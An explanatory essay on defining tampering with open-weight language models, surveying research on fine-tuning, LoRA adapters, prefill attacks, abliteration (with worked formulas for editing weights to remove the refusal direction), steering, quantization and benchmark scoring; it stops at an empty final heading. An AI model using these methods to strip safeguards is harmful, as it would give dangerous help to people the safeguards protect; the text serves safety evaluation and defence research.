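# What counts as tampering with an open-weight model

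## What is an open-weight model, and what are its safeguards?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have all released well-known open-weight language models. Closed models such as Claude stay on the company's own servers, and customers send text to them over the internet. "Open source" is a stricter term, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for releases that also include training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the full data recipe.

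The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Most of the capable open-weight models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Models this capable could help someone do serious harm, so developers train safeguards into them, meaning properties intended to stop harmful use. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets the safeguards and can alter both.

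### One request, step by step

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows a complete input to gpt-oss-120b, a model from August 2025. In the example, a user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. Before the model receives the question, software puts it into a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who wrote what. The finished text contains a system message (the model's identity, the date, and a low setting for reasoning effort), a developer message (an instruction to use a friendly tone and a function that looks up the weather), the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model receives all of this as one sequence to continue. Chat models generally work this way, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing open-weight models.

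The person running the model controls every part of that text. They can rewrite or delete the system message, and they can write the first words of the assistant's answer and have the model continue from there, which researchers call prefilling. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, so that a business offering the model to the public can enforce its rules on its customers. This ranking doesn't constrain someone who writes all three. A template can also include a safety instruction, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) demonstrates, but the person running the model can remove it.

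Next, the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (common words, pieces of words, punctuation) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, which for gpt-oss has 201,088 entries. The tokenizer is part of the download. In Hugging Face's software it also holds the chat template, as the company's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains. Anyone who downloads the tokenizer can add tokens or change where a word is split, so that the same sentence enters the model as different numbers.

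The model looks up a vector for each token, 2,880 numbers long in gpt-oss, and passes it through 36 layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by matrices of weights and adds the result back to it. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. They exist only while the model runs, whereas the weights are stored in a file.

Someone with the model on their own machine can change its weights or its activations. They can change the weights by training the model further, editing or deleting individual weights, merging them with those of a related model, or storing them at lower numerical precision (quantization). OpenAI itself ships most of gpt-oss's weights at 4.25 bits each, which lets a model of 117 billion parameters fit on a single 80 GB processor. They can also leave the weights unchanged and attach an activation hook, a piece of code that reads or overwrites the vector at a chosen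 layer as the model runs.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each of the 201,088 tokens, and a standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature. Lowering it concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. A decoding rule then picks one token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random, sometimes from a shortlist. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. In OpenAI's example, the continuation is a short note that the weather function is needed, followed by a call to that function.

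The decoding rule is not part of the weights. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies* describes it as a separate configuration that users can set and save with the model. They can raise the temperature, exclude certain tokens, or generate a hundred answers and keep the one they want. This matters for safeguards because a refusal is only a likely continuation. If a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, a user who generates a hundred answers can expect about one that opens differently.

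### Fine-tuning and adapters

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on one of these changes, fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. At each step, the software measures how much probability the model gives to the desired next tokens, computes which way to move each weight to raise that probability, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. A weight matrix W becomes W' = W + ΔW.

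Updating every entry of every matrix takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W and to learn the change as a product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with r much smaller than either d or k. The number of trained parameters falls from d × k to r × (d + k). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the example sizes in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers and LoRA adjusts 65,536, or one for every 256. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

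The pair of small matrices is called an adapter. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file needed for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB, although running the adapted model still requires the full original model. An adapter's owner can keep it in a separate file and add its output each time the model runs, or merge it by computing W + BA once and saving the sum as new weights. Both methods produce the same outputs, apart from rounding, but only merging changes the original matrices. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tamper resistance, lists LoRA among the cheap methods that have made tampering more accessible.

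### Three kinds of safeguard

The usual safeguard is refusal training. After the main training run (pretraining), developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, reward it for refusing, or do both. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a method it calls deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge of the subject intact. According to Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning in general typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over the model's underlying capabilities, which survive and can be revived with a little more training.

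Unlearning targets a model's hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method, later known as RMU, that trains on hazardous and harmless text at once. It pushes the model's activations on hazardous text along an "unlearning direction", away from their usual values, and penalises any departure from the original model on harmless text to limit damage to everything else. It is still unclear whether this erases the knowledge or only blocks the usual way of accessing it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the information often remains and is easy to recover.

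The remaining option is to keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models of 6.9 billion parameters, removing biology text that could be used for both medicine and weapons. Their filter first searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two, which is about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples then scores the rest, and the filter removes those above a threshold. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation for training. For their strictest model, they left out the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged. This was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and much of it was presumably harmless biology.

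Developers combine these methods. OpenAI gave gpt-oss refusal training and also filtered its training data for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size. One drawback of filtering is that a developer has to decide on it before the expensive part of training. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using a dangerous document that somebody pastes into the prompt.

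These safeguards are all built into the weights. Companies that host models add other protections, such as classifiers that filter requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans. These filters are separate programs on the host's computers, and a person who runs the model alone can leave them out. This takes no skill, which is why Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable. OpenAI tells businesses that build on gpt-oss that they may need to recreate such protections themselves. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute still sees some use in releasing filters with a model, since they help against accidents and unsophisticated users. After release, the developer can withdraw the download but cannot repair a weak safeguard in the copies that people already have.

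### Accident and attack

People also lose safeguards without meaning to. A company may fine-tune a model on its own harmless records and end up with one that refuses less than before. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering and set it against malicious tampering, where the person wants the refusals gone. (Researchers disagree about what else the word "tampering" should cover.)

Qi and colleagues make a related distinction between average-case safety, which is how likely an ordinary user is to remove a safeguard by mistake, and worst-case security, which is whether any adversary can remove it on purpose. The average case is a model's mean harmfulness after the modifications people commonly make, and testers can estimate it from a sample of typical fine-tuning jobs. The worst case is the model's maximum harmfulness after any modification open to the attacker. One successful attack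 is enough to show that a safeguard can be removed, so testers have to search for one. Hossain and colleagues, for example, run 40 trials of each attack on each model, with different settings, and report the most harmful result that leaves the model's general ability largely intact.

The result therefore depends heavily on M. If a tester leaves a type of change out of M, the maximum can only fall or stay the same, so the safeguard can look stronger even though nobody has improved it.

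A developer can legitimately limit M as long as it states the limits. Qi and colleagues compare this to safe certification, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The developer should also state what resources it assumes the attacker has. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release, it assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a large computing budget, which is a much harder test than one that assumes a hobbyist with one graphics card.

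### How researchers measure the damage

Experiments on refusal usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the common definition, in which a request counts as a success if a judge accepts at least one of up to K answers, and the rate is the fraction of requests that succeed. Changing K alone can change the rate substantially. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so p = 1% and K = 90 give about 60%.

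The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an older attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword judge, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under a language model that followed stricter written criteria. They also read the 50 selected answers from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

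Those stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who wrote 313 forbidden prompts, or took them over from earlier collections, and built a judge to go with them. The judge records whether the model refused, rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

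StrongREJECT scores answers from 0 to 1, and a refusal or an answer with no usable content scores 0. Souly and colleagues compared judges with human raters on 1,361 answers. On average, keyword matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48, and their own judge overstated it by 0.01. A mean StrongREJECT score is not a success rate. A model that scores 0.5 on every prompt and a model that refuses half the prompts and scores 1 on the rest both average 0.5. If only scores above 0.5 count as successes, the first model's success rate is 0% and the second's is 50%.

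Tests of unlearning and filtering measure knowledge, and most papers use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark from Li and colleagues. It has about 1,270 questions by the count in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), each with four possible answers, so guessing yields 25%. A guesser's score has a standard error of roughly 1.2 percentage points, so a difference between 24% and 26% means little. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or borders on it, because publishing the material itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks what a malicious user would need. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model can know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. An unlearned model's low score is reassuring only if it stays low after testers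 have modified the model.

Researchers use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which gpt-oss-120b scores 90.0%, to check a model's general ability. An attack that removes a model's refusals can also badly damage its abilities, and the damaged model may still comply with every request. Hossain and colleagues therefore impose a utility constraint, counting an attack's result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, drops by no more than 10% from its original value. They found that without this constraint, some models scored as harmful on StrongREJECT after losing much of the ability that would make their help useful. Defences need the same check, because a model that has lost most of its scientific knowledge would also score 25% on WMDP-Bio.

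## What do researchers mean by tampering?

The main published definitions of tampering all include fine-tuning a model to strip its safeguards. They differ on what else to include.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, define tampering attacks as attacks that modify a model's weights. This includes pruning, which sets some weights to zero. They introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the finished model will withstand real ones. They tested only fine-tuning attacks, in up to 26 variants with different learning rates, batch sizes and similar settings. They left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, use "tampering" only for fine-tuning that removes guardrails, and the attacker in their tests always updates the full set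 of weights. Qi and colleagues prefer the word "durable", which describes a safeguard that is impossible, or much harder, to remove by changing the weights.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, extended the definition to include changes to activations, the vectors a model computes as it runs. They tested eleven attacks, five of which only change the prompt. They class the other six as tampering: full fine-tuning, training an adapter on relevant data, training an adapter on harmless encyclopedia text, pruning, and two attacks that shift the model's vectors as it runs. One of these two shifts the vectors the model looks up for each token. This is close to changing the input, but no typed text could produce the shifted vectors. Che and colleagues wanted a harsher stress test for both closed and open models. An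 evaluator can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the worst behaviour found that way is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Hossain and colleagues adopted this definition for their benchmark.

Casper and colleagues give an open-ended list of "fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, or other interventions". Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Elsewhere they name merging, quantization, the insertion of hidden triggers, and distillation (training a second model to imitate the first). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, describes tampering as modifying a released model directly. But its list of what a worst-case test should cover includes distillation, which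 leaves the released model unchanged.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses "tampering" most broadly. Its term "training-free tampering" covers combining hostile system prompts with prefilled answers, as well as removing refusal from a model's internal representations. Other researchers study the same attacks under different names. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, distinguish prefilling from both jailbreak prompts and parameter changes. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe prefilling and abliteration (removing the activation direction associated with refusal) as inference-time attacks. However, their version of abliteration permanently edits the weight matrices, so it would count as tampering under Tamirisa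 and colleagues' definition.

| Whose definition | Fine-tuning | Other weight changes | Activations | Prompts and prefilled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but untested | No | No |
| Che and colleagues; Hossain and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Casper and colleagues; Tse and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
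| *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Component, access or effect

Most of these definitions count a change as tampering based on which part of the model it alters. Some cover only the weights, while others also cover activations. This is the easiest rule to apply, because a tester can check what changed without knowing the motive or the effect. But it can classify attacks with the same effect differently. Someone can remove the refusal direction with an activation hook or by editing the weights, and a definition limited to weights covers only the edit.

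Another option is to define tampering by access, as any change that a customer of a hosted model could not make. This fits the reason people worry about open weights in particular. Casper and colleagues observe that jailbreaks threaten both open and closed models, while open-weight models also face tampering. But the definition would then depend on what hosts choose to sell, and fine-tuning would stop counting as tampering as soon as a company offered it. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service, and Che and colleagues count those models, along with leaked ones, among the targets of tampering.

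Permission is no easier to use as a test for tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) describes tamper resistance as concerning "unauthorized modifications". But developers release weights partly so that others can modify them, and Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning for neglected languages among the benefits of release.

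The third option is to define tampering by its effect. Hossain and colleagues consider a model "successfully tampered" if it complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. This is the closest of the three definitions to the harm that people care about, but it can't be applied until the result has been measured. It also can't be the whole definition, because if only changes that weaken a safeguard were tampering, a failed attack wouldn't count and no safeguard could ever resist tampering. Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by defining tampering by component and using the effect only to decide whether it succeeded.

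### Hard cases

The three rules give different answers for many ordinary things that people do with a model.

| Case | Changes weights or activations? | Needs a copy of the weights? | Weakens the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile system prompt | No | Usually not | It can weaken refusal |
| Prefilled answer | No | Yes, unless a host allows it | It can weaken refusal |
| 4-bit copy made to save memory | Yes | Yes | Only testing can tell |
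| Harmless fine-tune that weakens refusal | Yes | Yes, unless a host sells fine-tuning | Yes |
| Documents placed in the context | No | No | It gets around ignorance |
| New model trained from scratch | No | No | There is no safeguard to weaken |

A hostile system prompt is text that customers of hosted models can often write too, although they cannot delete the host's own prompt. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports on hostile system prompts combined with prefilling, so its category does not settle whether a system prompt alone would be tampering.

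Prefilling is harder to place. Normally the model draws its first token y₁ from P(y₁ | x), where x is the request. In a prefill attack, as Struppek and colleagues formalise it, the attacker fixes the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model draws the next one:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The function P is the same in both cases, and only the text it depends on has changed. A prefill is therefore just a longer prompt if we classify attacks by the component they change, but it differs from a prompt if we classify them by access, because the attacker writes in the model's part of the conversation. Struppek and colleagues wrote most of their prefills with an abliterated copy of Google's Gemma 3 that was already public. Their attack did not change the target's weights, but it relied on changes someone else had made to another model.

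If tampering is defined by which component changes, anyone who quantizes a model to fit it on their own computer has tampered with it. Struppek and colleagues used 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking as the models under test, while Casper and colleagues list quantization among the interventions known to impair safety. Both treatments are reasonable, because a 4-bit copy can be the normal way to run a large model and still refuse less often than the original. Testers have to compare the copy with the original to find out whether it does.

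Researchers differ on whether a harmless fine-tune counts as tampering. Che and colleagues include training on encyclopedia text among their tampering attacks, and Hossain and colleagues call such cases accidental tampering. Tse and colleagues classify them as accident risks and reserve "tamperability" for what malicious actors can do. But two people could train the same model on the same file with the same settings and end up with identical weights, even if one wanted to improve customer service and the other wanted to remove refusals. Intent therefore has no bearing on whether a safeguard survives a given change. It does matter for blame, and it affects how hard someone tries, since a malicious user whose first attempt fails will change the settings and run it again.

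Documents in the context are a problem for the effect rule. When a user pastes a biology paper into the prompt of a model trained on filtered data, the safeguard stays intact, and the model will lack that knowledge again in the next conversation. Yet the user gets the help that filtering was supposed to prevent. Casper and colleagues call this a tool-augmentation attack when the model fetches the material itself, and they regard it as an unsolved problem for open-weight models. They discuss it separately from the modifications they list as tampering, which seems right, although a developer who relies on filtering still has to worry about it.

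Training a new model from scratch is not tampering, but there is no sharp line between that and extensive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the computation used for pretraining, since someone with that much could train their own model without safeguards. They give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit.

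Rosati and colleagues add a stranger case. Inside each attention layer, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, the model multiplies a "query" vector q by a "key" vector k. Someone can multiply the weights and biases that produce q by a number α and divide those that produce k by the same number:

(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

An attacker can rescale a model's weights so that every output, including every refusal, stays the same apart from rounding. But fine-tuning moves the rescaled weights differently, so the change can make a later attack faster or slower. This rescaling is tampering if we classify by the component changed, but if we classify by effect, it isn't tampering until the attacker starts to train. It makes more sense to judge the rescaling and the training together. Rosati and colleagues allow an attack to include such preparation, and they ask for the computation it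 uses to be stated separately if the claim is about the attacker's total computation.

### The case for a narrow definition

Fine-tuning is easy to measure. Rosati and colleagues define the resistance of a model as the number of updates an attacker needs:

τ = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t updates, L is the model's average error on the attacker's training examples, E averages over the randomness in the attack, and ε is the error at which the attack counts as successful. A model with a larger τ resists that particular attack for longer.

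Dahlgren and Muhamed also want to know what happens along the way. They check the model every 100 steps of a 500-step attack, multiply a safety score by a capability score, and take the area under the resulting curve:

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

Safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio, and capability is the average score on three general benchmarks. A model that stays safe for 400 steps before failing gets a higher score than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish in the same state. Because the score multiplies safety by capability, it also penalises a defence that keeps the model safe by destroying its capability.

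Neither measure applies to prefilling, which involves no weight updates. If the definition of tampering included prefilling, testers would have to compare a thousand training steps with one typed sentence, and they have no agreed unit for doing so. Casper and colleagues note that even papers within tampering research differ in whether they measure attacks in tokens, steps, computation or effort.

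Prompting also has its own literature and benchmarks, such as HarmBench, which Hossain and colleagues describe as confined to prompt-based attacks. If tampering included prompts, the word would cover nearly every attack on a language model and would no longer be useful for identifying what is special about open weights. Fine-tuning is a sensible place to start. Rosati and colleagues argue that any broader guarantee must include resistance to it, and even Kuo and colleagues, who want wider testing, call it the most expressive class of attacks.

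### The case for a wide definition

An attacker doesn't care what the attack is called and will probably take the cheapest route that works. If c stands for the cost of each, the cost of getting harmful help from a model is

C = min(c_fine-tuning, c_abliteration, c_prefilling, …)

If prefilling already works and costs less than fine-tuning, making fine-tuning a hundred times more expensive does not change C. Kuo and colleagues make this argument about defences against fine-tuning. They reason that prefilling and abliteration need no training, that an attacker is likely to try them first, and that both fall within the access these defences already assume. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise calls robustness to harmful fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, and recommends testing models at the level of prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

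The cost of an attack also depends on who is attacking. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning software; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. A definition limited to weight changes is still relevant to ordinary users, because they can download a copy from which a professional team has already removed the safeguards. Only the team has to pay for the fine-tuning, so expensive attacks matter even when cheap ones exist, particularly if the cheap ones work less well.

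The argument from cost assumes that all the methods of attack achieve the same result, but whether they do depends on the safeguard. They mostly do when the safeguard is refusal. Kuo and colleagues note that attackers often use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals rather than to teach it anything new, and a prefilled answer can get past the same refusals. But prefilling can draw little out of a model that never learned the dangerous material. Fine-tuning can add that knowledge and a pasted document can supply it, so a tester of filtered models most needs to cover those two methods.

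A wide definition does make testing harder. Casper and colleagues say that testing every tampering attack would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and that no existing framework comes close to covering them all. Testers therefore have good reason to choose a few attacks, but they can't assume the others would fail. If a model's only safeguard is refusal, a test limited to fine-tuning leaves out the attacks that take the least work.

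## When is a change at run time the same as a change to the weights?

A change to a model's activations, decoding or tokenizer is often equivalent to a change to its weights, so definitions that cover only the weights can exclude a change in one place and include the same change in another. If two versions of a model give the same probabilities for every input, no test of their behaviour can distinguish them, and a safeguard that fails in one fails in the other. Some run-time changes have an exact equivalent of this kind in the weights, and others have none.

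### Removing a direction

Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged this vector over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. In all 13 chat models they studied, refusal depended on a single direction found this way.

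Call that direction r and scale it to length 1. To remove it from a vector h, subtract the part of h that points along r:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh) = (I − rrᵀ)h

The product rᵀh is a single number that measures how far h extends along r, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3), then rᵀh = 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has no component along r because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

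An activation hook can do this subtraction at every layer and every token while the model runs. The other way is to stop the model from ever producing the component. Write P for I − rrᵀ, e for the embedding, and Wt + b for what a layer adds, where t is the layer's internal vector, W its output matrix and b its bias (a fixed vector, if it has one). After n additions,

h = e + (W₁t₁ + b₁) + … + (Wₙtₙ + bₙ)

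Ph = Pe + (PW₁t₁ + Pb₁) + … + (PWₙtₙ + Pbₙ)

So replacing every W by PW, every b by Pb and every e by Pe produces the same stream as the hook. The internal vectors also match, because the first layer receives Pe in both versions and computes the same t₁, so the second layer receives the same input in both, and so on through the last layer.

The example shows why the embeddings need the same treatment. Suppose h is the sum of an embedding e = (1, 0, 1) and a layer's output Wt = (1, 1, 2), where t = (1, 1) and W has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then Pe = (0.64, −0.48, 1). The edited matrix PW has rows (0.64, −0.48), (−0.48, 0.36) and (1, 1), which gives PWt = (0.16, −0.12, 2). The sum is (0.8, −0.6, 3), as before. If the editor leaves the embedding unchanged, the sum is (1.16, −0.12, 3), which still has a component of 0.6 along r. Arditi and colleagues therefore list for editing the token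 embeddings, any positional embeddings, the output matrices of each layer's attention part and MLP (the part that processes each token separately), and all output biases. In gpt-oss-20b, where each layer contains many alternative sub-networks called experts, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the edit to each expert's matrix with one shared direction.

These formulas treat activations as columns, with the matrix on the left, as Hu and colleagues do for LoRA. *S-LoRA* (2023) treats activations as rows and writes h = xW, so the projection goes on the right, W(I − rrᵀ). Kuo and colleagues also put it on the right, with a factor α for strength. For an MLP output matrix, the dimensions in their formula match only if activations are rows. Using the formula in code that treats activations as columns will either cause an error or produce a different edit, which filters the matrix's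 input instead of its output.

### Where the match breaks down

The derivation requires the removal to happen after every addition. Kuo and colleagues edit one layer at a time, so their edit matches a hook on that layer's output, while the other layers still add to r. A hook that clears r from the whole stream at layer 20 alone deletes what layers 1 to 19 put there. Those contributions reach layer 20 by plain addition, so there is no matrix along the way to edit. Editing the matrices that later layers apply to the stream comes close, but most models first rescale the stream by its overall length, which still includes the component that the hook would have removed.

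A weight edit and a run-time hook can also give different results when they remove only part of a direction. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) sometimes remove only a fraction a of the direction r, replacing W with W − a·rrᵀW. In the example, the embedding contributes 0.6 along r and the layer contributes 1.4. With a = 0.5, the weight edit halves each contribution and leaves 1.0. A hook that halves the running total after each addition halves the embedding's contribution twice and leaves (0.6 × 0.5 + 1.4) × 0.5 = 0.85, even if we hold t fixed. The two agree only if the hook acts on each new contribution separately.

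In some architectures, projecting the output matrix also doesn't give exactly the same result as projecting the stream. Gemma 3, for example, differs because it rescales each layer's output after the output matrix and before adding it to the stream.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare hooks and fine-tuning more generally. For small changes, shifting the input of an MLP has nearly the same effect as changing its weights, except that it can't imitate a change to the MLP's last matrix, though a hook placed after the MLP can. A hook placed after the MLP's output has joined the stream changes the running total and the new contribution together, whereas fine-tuning that MLP changes only the contribution. So neither method can express everything the other can. In their tests, trained hooks came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average,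 with 0.04% as many trained parameters. The tests used ordinary tasks, not attacks on safeguards, but the results give little reason to think of hooks as a weak substitute for training.

### Adapters and rounding

A LoRA adapter gives the same output whether or not it is merged into the weights, since (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx. The refusal edit is a rank-1 adapter of this kind. Since PW = W − r(rᵀW), setting B = −r and A = rᵀW gives W + BA = PW. In the example, A is (0.6, 0.8), and adding BA to W gives the edited matrix above. The same change can therefore be made with a hook, an edited weight file or a small adapter, and published definitions may put it in three different categories.

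Merging works for LoRA because the adapter runs in parallel with the original matrix and has no nonlinear step, as *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) explains. An older design, the bottleneck adapter, comes after the matrix and has a nonlinear step. Suppose the original weight is 1 and the adapter adds max(0, x). An input of 1 then gives 2, and an input of −1 gives −1. No single weight gives both outputs, so the adapter can't be merged into the matrix.

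Even with LoRA, the match is exact only in theory. In *Model merging leads to different output*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user with a 16-bit model and a 32-bit adapter found that only about 10% of the final activations stayed identical after merging. The reply was that some loss of precision is inevitable.

At 4 bits the loss can be drastic. In two common 4-bit formats, each weight is one of the values 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, multiplied by a scale that a block of 16 or 32 weights shares. Quantization to such a format is itself a weight change, with a known limit on its size:

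Q(w) = w + ε, with |ε| at most half the gap between neighbouring values

If the scale is 0.01, the nearest values that can be stored on either side of 0.02 are 0.015 and 0.03. A fine-tuning update that moves a weight from 0.02 to 0.022 disappears when the software rounds the merged weight back to 0.02. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to sort bank customers' questions. Accuracy was 93.0% with the adapter separate and 55.6% after a naive merge. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes how QLoRA, a popular way to fine-tune quantized models, avoids the problem by keeping the update in a separate 16-bit adapter and never rounding it.

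A tester who merges an attacker's adapter into a 4-bit model could therefore see the attack fail when the unmerged adapter would have worked. A guarantee that covered every weight change up to a given size would also cover any rounding of the weights within that size. This argument doesn't apply to software that also rounds activations as the model runs, because those errors depend on the input.

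### Steering vectors, temperature and tokens

Several other run-time settings have an equivalent change to the stored weights. In the table, U is the output matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token, and c is a bias added to those scores.

| Change at run time | Equivalent stored change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant vector v after a layer | b becomes b + v | A bias term in that layer |
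| Set the temperature to T | U becomes U/T, and c becomes c/T | An output matrix separate from the embeddings |
| Ban token i | Lower c(i) by 100 or more | A bias on the output scores |
| Swap the numbers of tokens i and j | Swap rows i and j of the embeddings and of U | No change to where words are split |

Researchers disagree, at least in wording, about the first row. In *Why Steering Works* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues write a steering vector as a change to the bias and put it in the same formula as fine-tuning and LoRA. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". Both are right, but about different kinds of weight. A bias can add a constant to every input, but a matrix alone cannot, because it always sends a zero vector to zero. Llama models have no biases in these layers, so an editor would have to add them, which changes the architecture as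 well as the numbers. A bias can replace a steering vector only if the vector is the same for every token and every input, as it is when Arditi and colleagues add the refusal direction at one layer to make a model refuse harmless requests. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes a hook that removes a direction and then adds back a fixed vector. The equivalent weight change is a matrix edit plus a bias.

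Dividing the scores by a temperature T has the same effect as dividing every entry of the output matrix U by T. The scores are z = Uh, where h is the final hidden state, so z/T = (U/T)h. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. Doubling every entry of U also gives 88%. In models that use the same matrix for embeddings and output scores, an editor has to make a separate copy for the output first, or the inputs will change too.

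Customers of closed models can also make some of these changes. *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a documentation page for software that calls OpenAI's models, describes a setting that lets customers add a number from −100 to 100 to a token's score before sampling. OpenAI states that −100 will in most cases block the token. A reduction of 100 multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which in practice is a ban. So a company can offer customers a change equivalent to a weight edit without giving them access to the weights.

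Renumbering tokens only changes which row the model looks up. If "yes" is token 17 and "no" is token 42, swapping the two numbers in the tokenizer makes the model receive the vector for "no" whenever a user types "yes". Swapping the two rows of the embedding matrix does the same, and swapping rows of U has the corresponding effect on the output. If someone changes the tokenizer and the rows together, the changes cancel. But if the tokenizer splits a word into three tokens instead of one, the model receives a longer sequence, and no reordering of rows can reproduce that.

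### What no fixed weight edit reproduces

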